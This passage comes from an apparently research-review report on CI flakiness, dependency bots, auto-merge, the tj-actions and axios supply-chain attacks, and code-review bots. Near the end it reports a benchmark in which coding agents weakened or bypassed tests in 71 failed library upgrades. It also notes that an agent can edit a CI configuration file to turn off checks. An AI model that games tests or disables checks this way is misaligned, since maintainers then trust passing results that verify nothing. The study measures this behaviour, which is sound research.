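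In OpenStack, two-thirds of rerun builds failed again. If developers reran builds only when they had good reason to suspect a false alarm, most reruns should pass, so many developers there evidently rerun first and find out afterwards whether the failure was real. However, Brus and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 20 of 24 OpenStack contributors said they still debugged by hand after requesting a rerun.

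A single rerun is often a useful test of whether a failure is genuine. In 2026 data from Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues, the next run on unchanged code passed 57.7 percent of the time after one failure. After six or more failures, it passed only 3.5 percent of the time, so someone has to read the log instead of rerunning again.

Flakiness is still common. Ge and Zhang found at least one flaky build in about half of the projects they studied, and flaky tests caused 65 percent of the flaky failures. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers about 140,000 OpenStack build results from the year to June 2024. Roughly a fifth were failures that passed when the same code was rerun. OpenStack projects share tests, and one flaky test disrupted 16 projects, so most people who saw the false alarm had not helped write the test.

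### What teams did about unreliable checks

There is far more data on reruns than on whether the other responses reduce failures or make people read the results more carefully.

Quarantining a flaky test means removing it from the set of tests that can block a merge, and usually filing a bug report so that somebody will repair it. Google did this automatically for its flakiest tests. Micco warned that quarantine could hide a real bug, because the test may be flaky because of a fault in the program. Quarantine spared developers some interruptions, but Google's stock of flaky tests did not shrink, since new ones appeared about as fast as engineers fixed old ones.

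Brus and colleagues recommend something similar for OpenStack, where a job's result can stop counting towards whether a change may merge. Developers then have no reason to rerun the job and much less reason to look at it. *The Art of Managing Flaky Tests at Scale* (2025) describes a year-long effort by a large engineering organisation to avoid this. The organisation adjusted the sensitivity of its alerts because people were tiring of them, and added incentives to repair the tests.

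Flaky tests may take less time to repair than their number suggests. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2025) found that flaky tests often fail in clusters with a shared cause, so a developer can sometimes fix several at once. They cite an industrial case in which developers spent 1.28 percent of their time repairing flaky tests.

Software could also decide which builds to rerun. Brus and colleagues trained a statistical model on ten years of OpenStack reruns (called "rechecks"), using mainly the past reliability of each job and CI service. In a simulation on past data, the model skipped 86 percent of the reruns that failed, which would have saved roughly 262 years of computing time. Its predictions are only moderately accurate, so in use it would also skip some reruns that would have passed.

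A required check blocks merging until a named test or job passes. This makes a failure hard to ignore, unlike in the projects where Zampetti and colleagues saw teams merge despite a failed build, but nobody has to read the failure. If the required test is flaky, the quickest way to merge is to rerun it, so the requirement could strengthen the habit of rerunning failed tests without reading the failure. Jeon's release gate was also compulsory, and it passed a version based on checks that had never run.

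Merge queues address a separate problem, which is that two pull requests can each pass their tests alone but break the program together, for instance if one renames a function and the other calls it by its old name. A merge queue tests each change in combination with those ahead of it and merges it only if the result passes. This should keep such breakages out of the main version, but a flaky test can also make the extra test run fail. Xiao and colleagues describe how OpenStack runs tests when a developer uploads a change and again just before merging. If the second round fails, the change has to go back through the first, so one false alarm can lead to two more rounds of tests.

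### The CI service as a target

A CI service follows instructions in a configuration file stored with the code. One line in that file can turn off the tests or make the service ignore their results, and a coding agent can edit it as easily as a person can. People have little reason to open the file while everything passes. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues found changes to a workflow's configuration file in 2.8 percent of the intervals between successful runs, compared with 9.2 percent when new code ended a streak of failures.

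Some settings aren't in the file. Ge and Zhang traced 4.7 percent of flaky failures to conditions outside the project's recorded code, including expired access keys and missing permissions. A change to one of these conditions doesn't appear in a pull request, so code reviewers don't see it.

CI also runs code from strangers on machines that may hold a project's access keys. GitHub therefore added a human check, making some builds from first-time contributors wait until a maintainer approves them. Ge and Zhang counted 102,878 such builds, which waited a median of 1.5 hours and a mean of 20 hours. The data don't show how many attacks the rule prevented, or whether maintainers read the code before approving it.

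Approving newcomers doesn't help if the danger comes from a component the project already trusts. GitHub Actions lets a team build its workflow from ready-made parts, called actions, that other people maintain. One of these, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files a pull request changes, and more than 23,000 repositories used it. In March 2025, attackers gained access to the action and redirected its existing version labels to malicious code. According to GitHub's security advisory and an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the code printed passwords and access keys in build logs. In public repositories, anyone could read those logs.

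Even a careful reviewer in an affected project would have had nothing to review, because the configuration file still named the same version of the action as the week before. Only the code behind that version label had changed. The attack also did not depend on a mistake in the project's own software, because the action ran as part of the project's automated checks.

The main defence is pinning, which means naming the exact commit of a component instead of a version label. An attacker can move a label to other code but can't change what a commit contains, so a project that had pinned an earlier, clean commit kept running it during the attack. Pinning doesn't help a team that pins a malicious commit, or one whose pinned component downloads something else while it runs. It also keeps a component's old faults in place until somebody proposes an update and somebody else accepts it.

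## How did developers treat the stream of updates from dependency bots?

Before dependency bots, projects often stayed on old versions of their libraries because nobody proposed newer ones. *Securing Dependencies* (Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 69 percent of developers whose projects used libraries with known security holes were unaware of the problem. Bots now propose the updates. Dependabot alone opened more than 75 million pull requests in 2022, according to *Reducing Alert Fatigue via AI-Assisted Negotiation* (2025).

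### What an update asks of its reader

Suppose the calendar program uses version 2.3.4 of its time-zone library, and version 2.3.5 comes out. Dependabot opens a pull request that changes the version number in the file listing the project's libraries. The title names the library and both versions. The description usually includes release notes and a badge with a compatibility score, which estimates from other projects' builds how likely the update is to work. If the update fixes a security hole, maintainers with the right permissions also see a panel showing how severe the hole is. The CI service then builds the calendar with the new version.

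The maintainer sees a one-line change, but the code that changed is in the library. To check the update carefully, she would have to read the release notes, find where the calendar uses the altered functions, and make sure that the tests cover those uses. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) found that Dependabot failed to supply release notes in about a quarter of its pull requests.

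A small change in a library can break programs that use it. *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) describes a database library that changed the format in which programs request sorted results. A program that sorted results only in one rarely used report could pass all its tests and still fail when someone ran that report.

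### More upgrades, but few merged pull requests

Mirhosseini and Parnin compared 7,470 JavaScript projects. Of these, 2,578 used Greenkeeper, an early dependency bot, and 3,619 displayed a badge that turned red when their libraries were out of date. The other 1,273 used neither. Projects with Greenkeeper upgraded libraries 1.6 times as often as projects with neither, and projects with a badge 1.4 times as often. Some of this difference probably comes from the kind of team that installs such tools, since the Greenkeeper projects were about twice as popular as those with neither.

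Developers merged only 32 percent of Greenkeeper's pull requests in projects with CI and 26 percent in projects without it. Failed builds explain only part of this, because just 24 percent of the builds failed. On these figures, developers left unmerged about six in ten of the updates that passed. Some updates had little value, because library authors occasionally published several versions within minutes to correct mistakes, and each version produced another pull request.

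Some of the updates developers accepted caused trouble. Projects with Greenkeeper recorded about 136,000 upgrades and 22,000 downgrades, and the downgrades came two or three days after the upgrades on average. Downgrades were 35 percent more frequent than in projects without either tool, but upgrades had increased by more than that, so there is no sign that a typical upgrade was more likely to be reversed.

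The 62 developers in the accompanying survey worried mainly that an update would break something, that its consequences would be hard to understand, and that adapting to it would take a lot of work. They worried least about finding out about new versions. Greenkeeper had taken over that task, but it made developers face the harder tasks more often. Mirhosseini and Parnin identified two reactions: upgrade suspicion, in which one bad update makes a developer reluctant to accept others, and notification fatigue, in which people ignore a tool's messages because there are too many.

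### Warnings about builds that were already broken

Greenkeeper also opened an issue when a project's build failed with a new library version that the project's settings would accept automatically. *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch* (Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues, 2023) examined 93,196 of these reports from 9,632 projects. In a typical project, the bot opened about half of all issues from its first report onwards. The share was 42 percent in projects with at least the median number of issues. Across the whole dataset it was about 14 percent, partly because the total includes issues from before the bot arrived.

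Projects closed 82 percent of the reports, a slightly higher share than for other issues. But developers commented on only 9 percent of the reports, compared with 75 percent of other issues, and 99 percent of the reports that stayed open had no visible developer activity. Closing an issue takes one click, and another bot can do it, so the high closure rate isn't evidence that people investigated the reports.

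Many reports were false alarms. Developers said so in about one in five comments, but Greenkeeper's own follow-up test is better evidence. For most reports, the bot ran the build again with the old library version. This build should have passed if the new version had caused the failure, but 51,720 of these builds, more than two-thirds, also failed. They account for about 55 percent of all reports. The researchers read the logs of 381 such cases and found causes including style violations, failing tests, missing files and invalid access keys.

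The bot relied on the build result, so any fault in the build could produce a warning about the wrong library. It then commented again whenever that library released another version. Of the reports still open when that happened, 81 percent received only comments about further failures. As with flaky tests, a developer who skipped these messages would usually have been right but would have missed the real failures.

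### Higher merge rates with Dependabot

He and colleagues studied 1,823 projects that used Dependabot, covering 502,752 routine updates, and surveyed 131 developers. Developers merged 70 percent of the updates, half of those within about four hours. That merge rate is more than twice Greenkeeper's, but the researchers included only projects that had merged at least ten Dependabot pull requests, which excluded teams that ignored the bot from the start.

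Results vary across other samples. *Automated Dependency Management* reports a large study of Dependabot's adoption. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) and *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) cover two families of scientific software, Galaxy and nf-core.

| Study | Bot | Share of the bot's pull requests merged | Share of people's pull requests merged |
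|---|---|---|---|
| Mirhosseini and Parnin | Greenkeeper | 26–32% | – |
| He and colleagues | Dependabot, routine updates | 70% | – |
| *Automated Dependency Management* | Dependabot | 60% | – |
| Galaxy study | Dependabot | 69% | 89% |
| nf-core study | Dependabot | 72% | 97% |
| nf-core study | Renovate, a rival bot | 98% | 97% |

The two nf-core figures for bots suggest developers' attitudes to automated updates vary. Renovate may have proposed easier updates there, or teams may have configured it to merge its own pull requests.

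An update can go unmerged without a developer having rejected it. He et al. inspected ten updates that were closed without a merge and found that Dependabot itself had closed nine of them, because a newer version had come out or a developer had updated the library by hand. Some survey respondents used the bot only as a reminder and always did the update themselves.

Projects did become more up to date. In 613 JavaScript projects, the average gap in age between the installed version of a library and the newest one fell from 74 to 49 days in the three months before adoption, then to 25 days in the three months after. Despite the earlier decline, a regression discontinuity analysis showed a drop of 31 days at adoption, though part of this may reflect teams updating old libraries at about the time they installed the bot.

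### The compatibility score

GitHub's compatibility score could have eased maintainers' suspicion of upgrades, but He and colleagues found a known score on only 3.4 percent of Dependabot's pull requests. The score is the share of builds that passed when other projects made the same update, so a maintainer with few tests could benefit from those projects' tests.

Rombaut, Cogo and Hassan (2024), in *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management*, explain why scores were scarce. Dependabot counts only updates between exactly the same two versions, in projects whose tests passed beforehand, and shows no score until it has five results. An update from 2.3.3 to 2.3.5 therefore doesn't count toward the score for updating from 2.3.4 to 2.3.5. In their data, 83 percent of version pairs had fewer than five results.

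The scores that did appear were hard to use, because about three-quarters of them were above 90 percent. If a score is based on only five results, an update that breaks one project in five would still score 100 percent about a third of the time. A passed check may also have nothing to do with the library, since about 11 percent of the checks that the researchers classified did unrelated jobs, such as adding a label to the pull request.

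Developers merged 80 percent of updates with a perfect score and 30 percent of those with a score below 80 percent. This doesn't prove that they relied on the score, since an update that breaks many other projects will often break their own build too. Almost half of the surveyed developers were neutral on whether the score was effective, possibly because they had rarely seen one.

### What happened to security holes

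Developers have more reason to read an update that closes a security hole. According to He and colleagues, *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, 2021) found that projects merged 65 percent of these updates, most of them within a day. The study covered an early version of Dependabot that could merge its own pull requests, so a quick merge didn't always mean a person had responded quickly.

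Mohayeji and colleagues studied GitHub's later, built-in version in 978 JavaScript projects from June 2019 to May 2020. Developers merged 57 percent of 4,195 security updates, and the researchers found no case of a project reversing one. This record is much better than Greenkeeper's, perhaps because the built-in service proposes the lowest version that fixes the vulnerability, which tends to change less than the newest version.

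Of the 4,978 security holes, merged bot updates fixed 53 percent, developers fixed 30 percent by hand, and 16 percent remained open. Some of the manual fixes used the exact version the bot had proposed, even though a newer one was available. The merge rate therefore understates how much attention developers paid to the warnings.

In an earlier paper on the same data, *Investigating the Resolution of Vulnerable Dependencies with Dependabot Security Updates* (2023), Mohayeji and colleagues estimated that projects fixed almost a third of the vulnerabilities within a day and most within two weeks. But they also estimated that a vulnerability had an 18 percent chance of staying open for more than a year. Low-severity vulnerabilities were 2.3 times as likely as critical ones to stay open that long, so developers were prioritizing, at least to some extent.

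The number of updates also seems to have mattered. Projects that received three or four security updates during the year fixed 91 percent of their vulnerabilities, while those that received eleven or more fixed 84 percent. Notification fatigue could explain the lower figure, but so could those projects having a more complicated set of libraries. Projects with one or two updates did worst, at 76 percent, which fatigue can't explain. The bot's share of the fixes rose steadily from 53 percent in the projects with the fewest updates to 71 percent in those with the most.

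### Ignoring everything and accepting everything

A team that ignores every update leaves known security holes open, while a team that accepts every update no longer provides a check by approving them. Both habits save time when there are too many updates to read, and which one a team develops depends largely on what the updates are like.

Developers are more tempted to ignore a bot's updates when most seem irrelevant, many warnings are false, or accepting an update means rewriting code. The median project in He and colleagues' study had received 204 pull requests from Dependabot. The five libraries with the most updates were all used mainly as development tools, which people using the finished software never run.

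Developers are more tempted to accept updates when builds nearly always pass and merging takes one click. One developer told the researchers, "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests." Another, who mentioned merging about 60 updates a day, could not tell whether attackers had published some of them and wanted a central authority to check new releases. Reading 60 updates at five minutes each would take five hours, so this developer could hardly have checked them all.

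The same team can respond quickly to some updates and neglect others. In the survey, 85 percent of developers said they responded quickly when an update was safe to merge, and 63 percent said they ignored it or responded more slowly when it wasn't. For many of them, "safe" meant that the tests had passed, so which updates a person looked at more closely depended on the build result.

Teams may not base their trust in updates on the tests they have. Mohayeji and colleagues found that projects with and without testing tools both merged an average of 54 percent of their security updates. Projects with both tests and CI merged 58 percent, compared with 55 percent for projects with neither. The quality of the tests may matter more than their presence, but some teams evidently accepted updates without tests that could justify doing so.

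A failed build doesn't always prevent a merge. In the data on compatibility scores, developers merged 28 percent of Dependabot's updates whose checks had failed, while Mirhosseini and Parnin had found a rate of only 2 percent for Greenkeeper. Maintainers often know that a failure is unrelated to the update, or may assume so after enough false alarms.

### Caps, schedules and groups

Teams usually started with frequent updates and cut back later. In He and colleagues' sample, 56 percent of configurations set Dependabot to check for new versions daily. But 43 percent of the projects had changed at least one setting that affects the number of notifications, and 336 projects had lengthened the interval between checks. Dependabot also limits how many of its pull requests can be open at once, normally to five, though one developer set the limit to one. When teams changed the limit more than three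 months after adoption, they lowered it 62.5 percent of the time.

A cap limits the backlog, but it can also hide neglect. If the calendar's maintainer leaves five routine updates unread, the bot proposes no more, so she doesn't hear about later versions. With a monthly schedule, a library that has three releases in a month produces one pull request instead of three, but fixes arrive later. Teams can also tell the bot to ignore particular libraries, and 10 percent of configurations included such a rule.

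Developers most wanted grouping, which puts several updates into one pull request, and 29 of 84 respondents asked for it. Greenkeeper had grouped some libraries whose parts are released together, and Renovate offered grouping by March 2023, when Dependabot still opened a separate pull request for each library. Grouping can also be necessary, because some libraries work only when updated together.

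Grouping updates makes a failed build harder to diagnose. If ten independent updates each have a 5 percent chance of breaking the build, a group containing all ten will fail about 40 percent of the time, and a maintainer then has to find out which update is responsible. If the build passes, she has ten sets of release notes to read before deciding whether to merge the group, and may well read none of them.

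GitHub also reduced the stream itself. Dependabot stopped opening pull requests in inactive projects, and GitHub expected to cut alerts about JavaScript packages by about 15 percent with a feature that dismisses false positives. A cooldown can also reduce the number of updates, but teams seldom use one for that reason alone. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) identified the motive in 92 cases, and only six were purely about reducing noise or maintenance work.

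In a study by He and colleagues, 206 projects, or 11.3 percent, had removed Dependabot, although 26 of them belonged to one organisation that removed it in a single month. Only 27 projects gave reasons, sometimes more than one. Nine mentioned notification fatigue, seven the lack of grouped updates, and seven problems with the software that installs their libraries. Most projects continued to automate their updates, with 141 of the 206 switching to another bot or an automated process of their own, usually Renovate.

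Three projects stopped using Dependabot because it had no auto-merge feature, and 19 survey respondents asked for one. GitHub had refused to provide it because malicious releases could then spread without a maintainer's supervision, but teams were already using other tools to merge about 8 percent of Dependabot's pull requests automatically.

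## What happened when updates were merged without anyone reading them?

With auto-merge, the calendar's maintainer can write a rule that allows Dependabot's pull requests to be merged whenever the build passes. A script then merges an update to the time-zone library overnight, a few minutes after the bot proposes it. The maintainer's only decision was to write the rule, perhaps two years earlier.

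In the data from He and colleagues, 8.17 percent of Dependabot's pull requests merged this way, but that figure is an average across projects. Some teams relied on auto-merge much more, and one developer put the share at 99.99 percent. More than half of the configurations checked for new versions daily, so a project with auto-merge could easily adopt a new version within a day of its release.

GitHub also has an auto-merge feature, which developers can switch on for a particular pull request. Tanaka and colleagues found that about 14 percent of 1,462 popular repositories used it on at least one Dependabot pull request between July 2025 and April 2026. This figure leaves out third-party tools, so the share of projects using auto-merge was probably higher. But a repository was counted even if it used the feature only once, and a developer may have read the update before switching it on.

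Neither figure includes people who merge updates by hand as soon as the automated checks pass. They don't read the updates either, but GitHub logs each merge as a human decision.

### What a passed build proves about an update

If nobody reads an update, the project's tests have to catch any fault in it. Hejderup and Gousios measured how well tests do this in *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?* (2021). They chose Java projects that displayed badges for CI or code quality, so these projects were probably better tested than most. For 521 projects, they listed the library functions that each project's code could call and recorded which ones ran during its tests.

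In the median project, the tests ran 58 percent of these functions in direct dependencies, the libraries that the project itself uses. Those libraries use other libraries, called transitive dependencies. When the researchers included these, many projects' tests ran only about a fifth of the functions.

They then simulated bad updates in 262 projects. A program put small faults into the libraries, such as by changing a plus sign to a division sign, and ran each project's tests against the altered code. Across 1,122,420 such updates, the tests caught an average of 47 percent of the faults in direct dependencies and 35 percent in indirect ones.

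These rates overstate how well the tests catch faults, because the researchers put faults only into functions that the tests already ran. The tests would have missed a fault anywhere else. On average, tests ran 55 percent of the functions a project uses in its direct dependencies and caught 47 percent of the faults in the functions they ran. Together, these figures imply that tests catch about a quarter of all faults in the functions a project uses. This is a rough estimate, since the two averages come from different sets of projects.

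Some teams have much better reason to trust their tests than others. In a quarter of the projects, the tests caught at least 80 percent of the faults in direct dependencies. But a passing test run looks the same in every project, so a maintainer who has never measured her tests this way doesn't know whether her project is in that quarter.

Hejderup and Gousios also examined 22 real Dependabot updates by hand and judged four of them unsafe. The projects' tests had passed for three of those four. The researchers' own tool, which traces whether a project can reach the changed library code, flagged all four. It also flagged seven of the 15 safe updates, so a team using it would have to read almost half of its harmless updates.

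How much this matters depends on how often updates cause trouble. *Understanding Breaking Changes in the Wild* (2023) reports that 11.58 percent of updates to out-of-date Java libraries contained breaking changes that affected the project using them. A bot that proposes each new version as it appears should cause trouble less often, because each update changes less. Many breaking changes are also easy to notice, since a program that calls a deleted function usually won't compile.

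The harder cases are updates that change what a program does without causing a build error. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Spotify, which reported in September 2026 that an automated upgrade had passed its safety checks and then failed after deployment, affecting users.

### Whether anyone had read the library's code

A maintainer who merges an update unread may assume that the library's own developers have reviewed it. Imtiaz and Williams tested this assumption in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022), using the most downloaded packages in four registries, the public sites that projects download libraries from. They took up to ten recent updates of each package, traced the changed lines to the library's source repository and looked for signs that a second person had checked them.

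Reviewers had checked all of the changed code in only 11 percent of 24,610 updates, and none of it in 36.5 percent. The median update had 27.2 percent of its changed code reviewed. In npm, the main registry for JavaScript, the median was 5.9 percent. Many of these packages have only a few maintainers, who check outsiders' contributions but not each other's.

Even these figures may be too high, because a pull request counted as reviewed if one account opened it and another merged it, even if nobody left a comment or an approval. Dependabot's pull requests also counted if a person merged them, so a library's maintainer who merged an update because the tests passed would count as its reviewer, even though nobody had read it.

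The npm figure may also be wrong in the other direction, because many npm packages contain code that a program has converted from another form, and the researchers could not trace that code to its source. But the median was still only 6.1 percent among npm updates whose code they could fully trace.

A published package can also contain files that aren't in the source repository. Imtiaz and Williams found at least one such file in 20.1 percent of updates, and in 34.7 percent of those on npm. Most of these files seemed to be harmless by-products of packaging. But someone who reads every pull request in a library's repository won't see them, so an attacker can hide code in them.

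### The axios attack of 31 March 2026

Tests may catch an accidental fault, but they can miss an attack, because an attacker can add code that steals passwords without changing the library's normal functions. Testing an update can even do harm. The CI service has to install the update first, and installing a package can run a script included in it. Malicious code may then run on a machine with access keys before anyone has decided whether to merge.

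The 2025 attack on tj-actions used a component of the CI service. A year later, attackers used an ordinary library, Axios, which JavaScript programs use to send requests over the web. Cisco Talos puts its downloads at up to 100 million a week.

According to the project's own account, excerpted on a security mailing list by Solar Designer (2026), the attacker gained access to the lead maintainer's computer through a deception that involved impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting.

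The attacker then used the maintainer's npm account to publish two new versions of axios, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. Both added a dependency, plain-crypto-js, that installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS and Linux. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

Code review in the axios project could not have stopped this. According to Datadog Security Labs, the attacker published the versions directly from the stolen account and bypassed the project's CI, so there was no pull request to read. Snyk reports that people could download them from 00:21 to 03:29 UTC.

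Automation clearly helped spread the malicious versions, but there is little evidence about the role of dependency bots. The best first-hand account from a victim comes from OpenAI, where an automated workflow for signing macOS apps downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1. The workflow had access to a signing certificate, which OpenAI replaced, although it found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software. Adventures in Nodeland, a developer's blog, reports that OpenAI blamed a movable version label and the lack of a minimum age for new packages. Those settings could let a workflow fetch a new release without a bot proposing it.

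Snyk likewise considered the risk highest for CI jobs that installed the newest version available. Projects with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every library, were safer. The SANS Institute concluded that lockfiles specifying a particular version of axios had protected organisations. But dependency bots propose changes to these files, and the build of a bot's pull request installs the new version.

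The most direct evidence about bots is a message that Michael Straßberger (2026) sent to the same mailing list on the day of the attack. Straßberger wrote that automatic updates in Authelia, an open-source login system, might have run the malicious code on a CI machine, and guessed that other projects with auto-merge had run it too. It remains unclear how many bots proposed the malicious versions and how many projects merged them.

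The malicious versions of axios were available for only three hours, which must have limited the bots' role. If checks for new versions are spread evenly over time, about 13 percent of daily checks and 2 percent of weekly checks fell within those hours. In He and colleagues' data, half of the updates that developers merged took more than about four hours to merge, by which time the malicious versions would have been gone. But auto-merge can finish in minutes, and the build would install the package even if nobody merged the update. Datadog found that the Linux backdoor crashed inside containers, the isolated environments where many CI jobs run, so some projects may have installed it without further harm.

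### Waiting before updating

A cooldown is a set delay before a project may adopt a newly published library version. Renovate introduced one in 2019 because authors can withdraw a package from npm within 72 hours, which can break the build of any project that has already adopted it. GitHub added a cooldown to Dependabot in July 2025 and presented it mainly as a defence against malicious releases.

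Over the next ten months, 135 of the 1,462 repositories that Tanaka and colleagues studied switched it on. The largest monthly increases came in March and April 2026, perhaps partly because of the axios attack. Adopters tended to have more contributors and to receive more Dependabot pull requests, with a median of 54 during the study compared with 19 for the other repositories.

Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the motive is known, and the only motive for 75 projects. But 43 of those 75 were responding to a warning from a linter, a program that checks files for known mistakes. The decision to wait was therefore often a response to another automated check, and the team may not have thought much about how it handled updates.

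Nearly all adopters set one general delay for each type of package, and 64.3 percent of these delays were seven days. Developers who later changed the general delay always raised it, usually from three or four days to seven. No repository gave up the cooldown altogether during the study.

These adoption figures soon became outdated. In July 2026, Dependabot began waiting three days by default before proposing an update to a new release (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains that most malicious releases are caught within that time and that a longer wait would delay updates unnecessarily. With this default, the malicious versions of axios would have been removed almost three days before Dependabot proposed an update.

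But Dependabot's cooldown delays only its own pull requests. It would not have stopped OpenAI's workflow, because a CI job can install packages without Dependabot. Developers can also set a minimum package age in the program that installs packages. npm and several of its rivals now support this, but the setting protects only the machines on which someone has set it. OpenAI sped up its adoption of such settings after the axios attack, according to its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, but the later TanStack attack still reached the company.

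A cooldown of a few days also does little against a patient attacker, as GitHub acknowledges. In 2024, for example, somebody planted a backdoor in the compression software XZ Utils after a long effort to gain its maintainer's trust.

### The price of waiting, and who looks first

The cooldown also delays good updates. GitHub exempts security updates, so Dependabot still proposes those immediately, but it can recognise one only if somebody has reported the security hole it fixes. If the author of the time-zone library quietly fixes a hole in version 2.3.6 and announces it a week later, the fix waits until the announcement or the end of the cooldown, whichever comes first. Ordinary bug fixes always wait, and He and colleagues classed only 6.9 percent of Dependabot's pull requests as security updates.

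A few days' delay makes little difference to a neglected project, but a week's delay would be noticeable in a typical one. Three months after adopting Dependabot, the median project in He and colleagues' sample was only 3.6 days behind the newest versions. A few teams in Tanaka and colleagues' study made exceptions to the delay for libraries whose fixes they wanted immediately, such as cryptographic ones, or for packages from their own organisation.

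Waiting helps only if a person or a scanner finds the problem in the meantime. If every project waits three days and then merges automatically, an undetected malicious version reaches all of them on the fourth day. In the axios case, according to Apidog, the security company Socket's automated scanner flagged plain-crypto-js six minutes after its publication. By Snyk's times, that was about a quarter of an hour before the first malicious version of axios became available. A scanner like this doesn't need other projects to install the package first, so it would still work if everyone used a cooldown. The malicious versions were still available for three hours, so a delay was useful even after a quick detection.

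Ordinary bugs are a harder case because they are often discovered only when somebody installs the new version and has problems. Dependabot's compatibility score also depends on other projects trying the update first. If most projects wait the same three days, their builds will start at about the same time, and the first developers to decide will have few results from other projects.

### Coding agents and upgrades that break the program

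Dependabot changes a library's version number but leaves developers to adapt their code to the new version. A developer who has to do that will at least open the update. Coding agents can now adapt the code, so developers may lose this reason to read updates too.

Luo and colleagues tested how well agents upgrade libraries, using 203 real upgrades in which a bot had proposed a new version and a person had repaired the project's code before merging. They gave each agent the old project and told it to upgrade the library, but withheld the human repair and the updated tests they would use to grade its work. They had confirmed that those tests failed with only the new library or only the repair, and passed with both.

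The researchers tested ten combinations of a language model and the software that runs it as an agent. The most successful, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, completed 100 of the 203 upgrades. All ten failed on the same 65. Agents would do better on a typical week's updates, because the benchmark excludes updates that need no repair. Current models would probably do better too, since the researchers tested only GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the upgrades. They used the newer GPT-6 Astra only to help classify the failures.

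The most common fault in the 1,262 failed attempts was an incomplete repair (36.5 percent), in which the agent updated some of the affected code but missed the rest. In 31.5 percent, the adapted program ran but did the wrong thing.

After one upgrade, a database reported an error when numbers were too large instead of calculating a result. Two agents added or changed code to preserve the old behaviour. The project's old test had required that behaviour, so it gave the agents no sign that anything was wrong. Only the updated test, which the agents could not see, revealed the mistake.

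Agents relied on builds and tests much as people do. The Copilot tool with GPT-5.5 ran them in 169 of its 203 attempts but consulted the library's documentation or release notes in only 18. OpenAI's Codex with the same model consulted this material in 97 attempts but completed about as many upgrades, 99 compared with the Copilot tool's 100. When Luo and colleagues instructed agents to read the migration notes, search the whole project for affected code and check the result again, the Copilot tool completed 115 upgrades.

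In 71 of the failed attempts, the agent had weakened or bypassed tests. This count is approximate because language models assigned the labels, and the first two models agreed only moderately across the categories. The benchmark caught these attempts because the agents had no access to its final tests. A project that automatically merges an agent's upgrade has only the tests in its own repository, including any the agent has just rewritten.

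## What did code-review bots change in human review?

The term "code-review bot" covers two kinds of program. A coverage bot measures how much of the changed code the tests ran and posts the result under the pull request, which can save a maintainer from asking for a missing test. A language-model reviewer comments on the code itself and often proposes replacement lines, which can take over part of the maintainer's reading. Because the two affect different parts of her work, findings about one don't carry over to the other.

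### Coverage bots and the fall in discussion

The best-known finding about code-review bots is that developers communicate less after a project adopts one. It comes from the regression discontinuity study of coverage bots by Wessel and colleagues. Of the 1,194 projects, 730 had adopted Coveralls, 460 had adopted Codecov, and four used similar bots.

The table converts the study's logarithmic results to percentages and adds up a year of changes, treating any change that wasn't statistically significant as zero.

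| Monthly measure | Jump at adoption | Later change per month, relative to the old trend | After a year, relative to the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | +10% | +0.4% | +15% |
| Unmerged pull requests | −15% | −0.4% | −19% |
| Comments per merged pull request | +2.3% | −0.2% | About 0 |
| Comments per unmerged pull request | −2.5% | None | −2.5% |
| Time to merge | +29% | None | +29% |
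| Time to close without merging | None | −2.8% | −29% |

Comments on merged pull requests rose when the bot was introduced, and the later decline took about a year to cancel the rise. By the end of the study, the number of comments was between 0.5 percent above and 0.7 percent below the level expected from the old trend, a range that allows for rounding in the published figures.

Communication therefore decreased only in the sense that the trend after adoption was downward. The decline would have become noticeable if it had continued for several more years, but the study followed projects for only one year. The changes were also tiny. On a team whose pull requests typically draw four comments, the initial rise amounts to one extra comment in every eleven pull requests. By comparison, comments fell by about one per pull request after a team adopted its first CI service.

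Time to merge rose by 29 percent at adoption, and its trend did not change significantly afterwards. This does not support Wilson's suggestion that comments decreased because projects merged pull requests sooner. The model of comments also controls for time to close, so the unadjusted number of comments may have risen by more than 2.3 percent at first.

Other results from the same group don't suggest a large loss of discussion either. Before the main study, the researchers examined two projects that had adopted Codecov and found that comments increased in CakePHP and didn't change significantly in Julia. *GitHub Marketplace for Practitioners and Researchers to Date* (2022) reports that an earlier study of many kinds of bots in 93 projects found no consistent difference in comments before and after adoption.

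### Greater confidence in merging

The larger change was that projects merged more pull requests, rejected fewer, and took less and less time to close those they rejected. Wessel and colleagues asked 12 developers to explain these results. Nine of them had experience with the bots as both maintainers and contributors.

Eight of the 12 said they had more confidence in the review process. When Codecov reported that tests covered the new code, they were more willing to believe that the change was sound, and some asked fewer questions. Eight also said that the bot made the state of a contribution easier to see. A maintainer could reject a change by pointing to the report, without arguing at length about whether tests were necessary.

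These interviews are weaker evidence about communication. The researchers told the developers that communication had decreased and asked them why, so the developers were explaining a decline that had barely happened. When asked afterwards about their own projects, eight said they had seen less communication. One remembered a maintainer who always had to write that tests were missing until the bot began to do it. This is the study's clearest example of a comment that people stopped writing because they no longer needed to.

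Tests can run every line of code and still miss an important case, so a coverage report justifies only limited confidence. One interviewee worried about becoming "a bit overdependent on bots" and trusting them too much.

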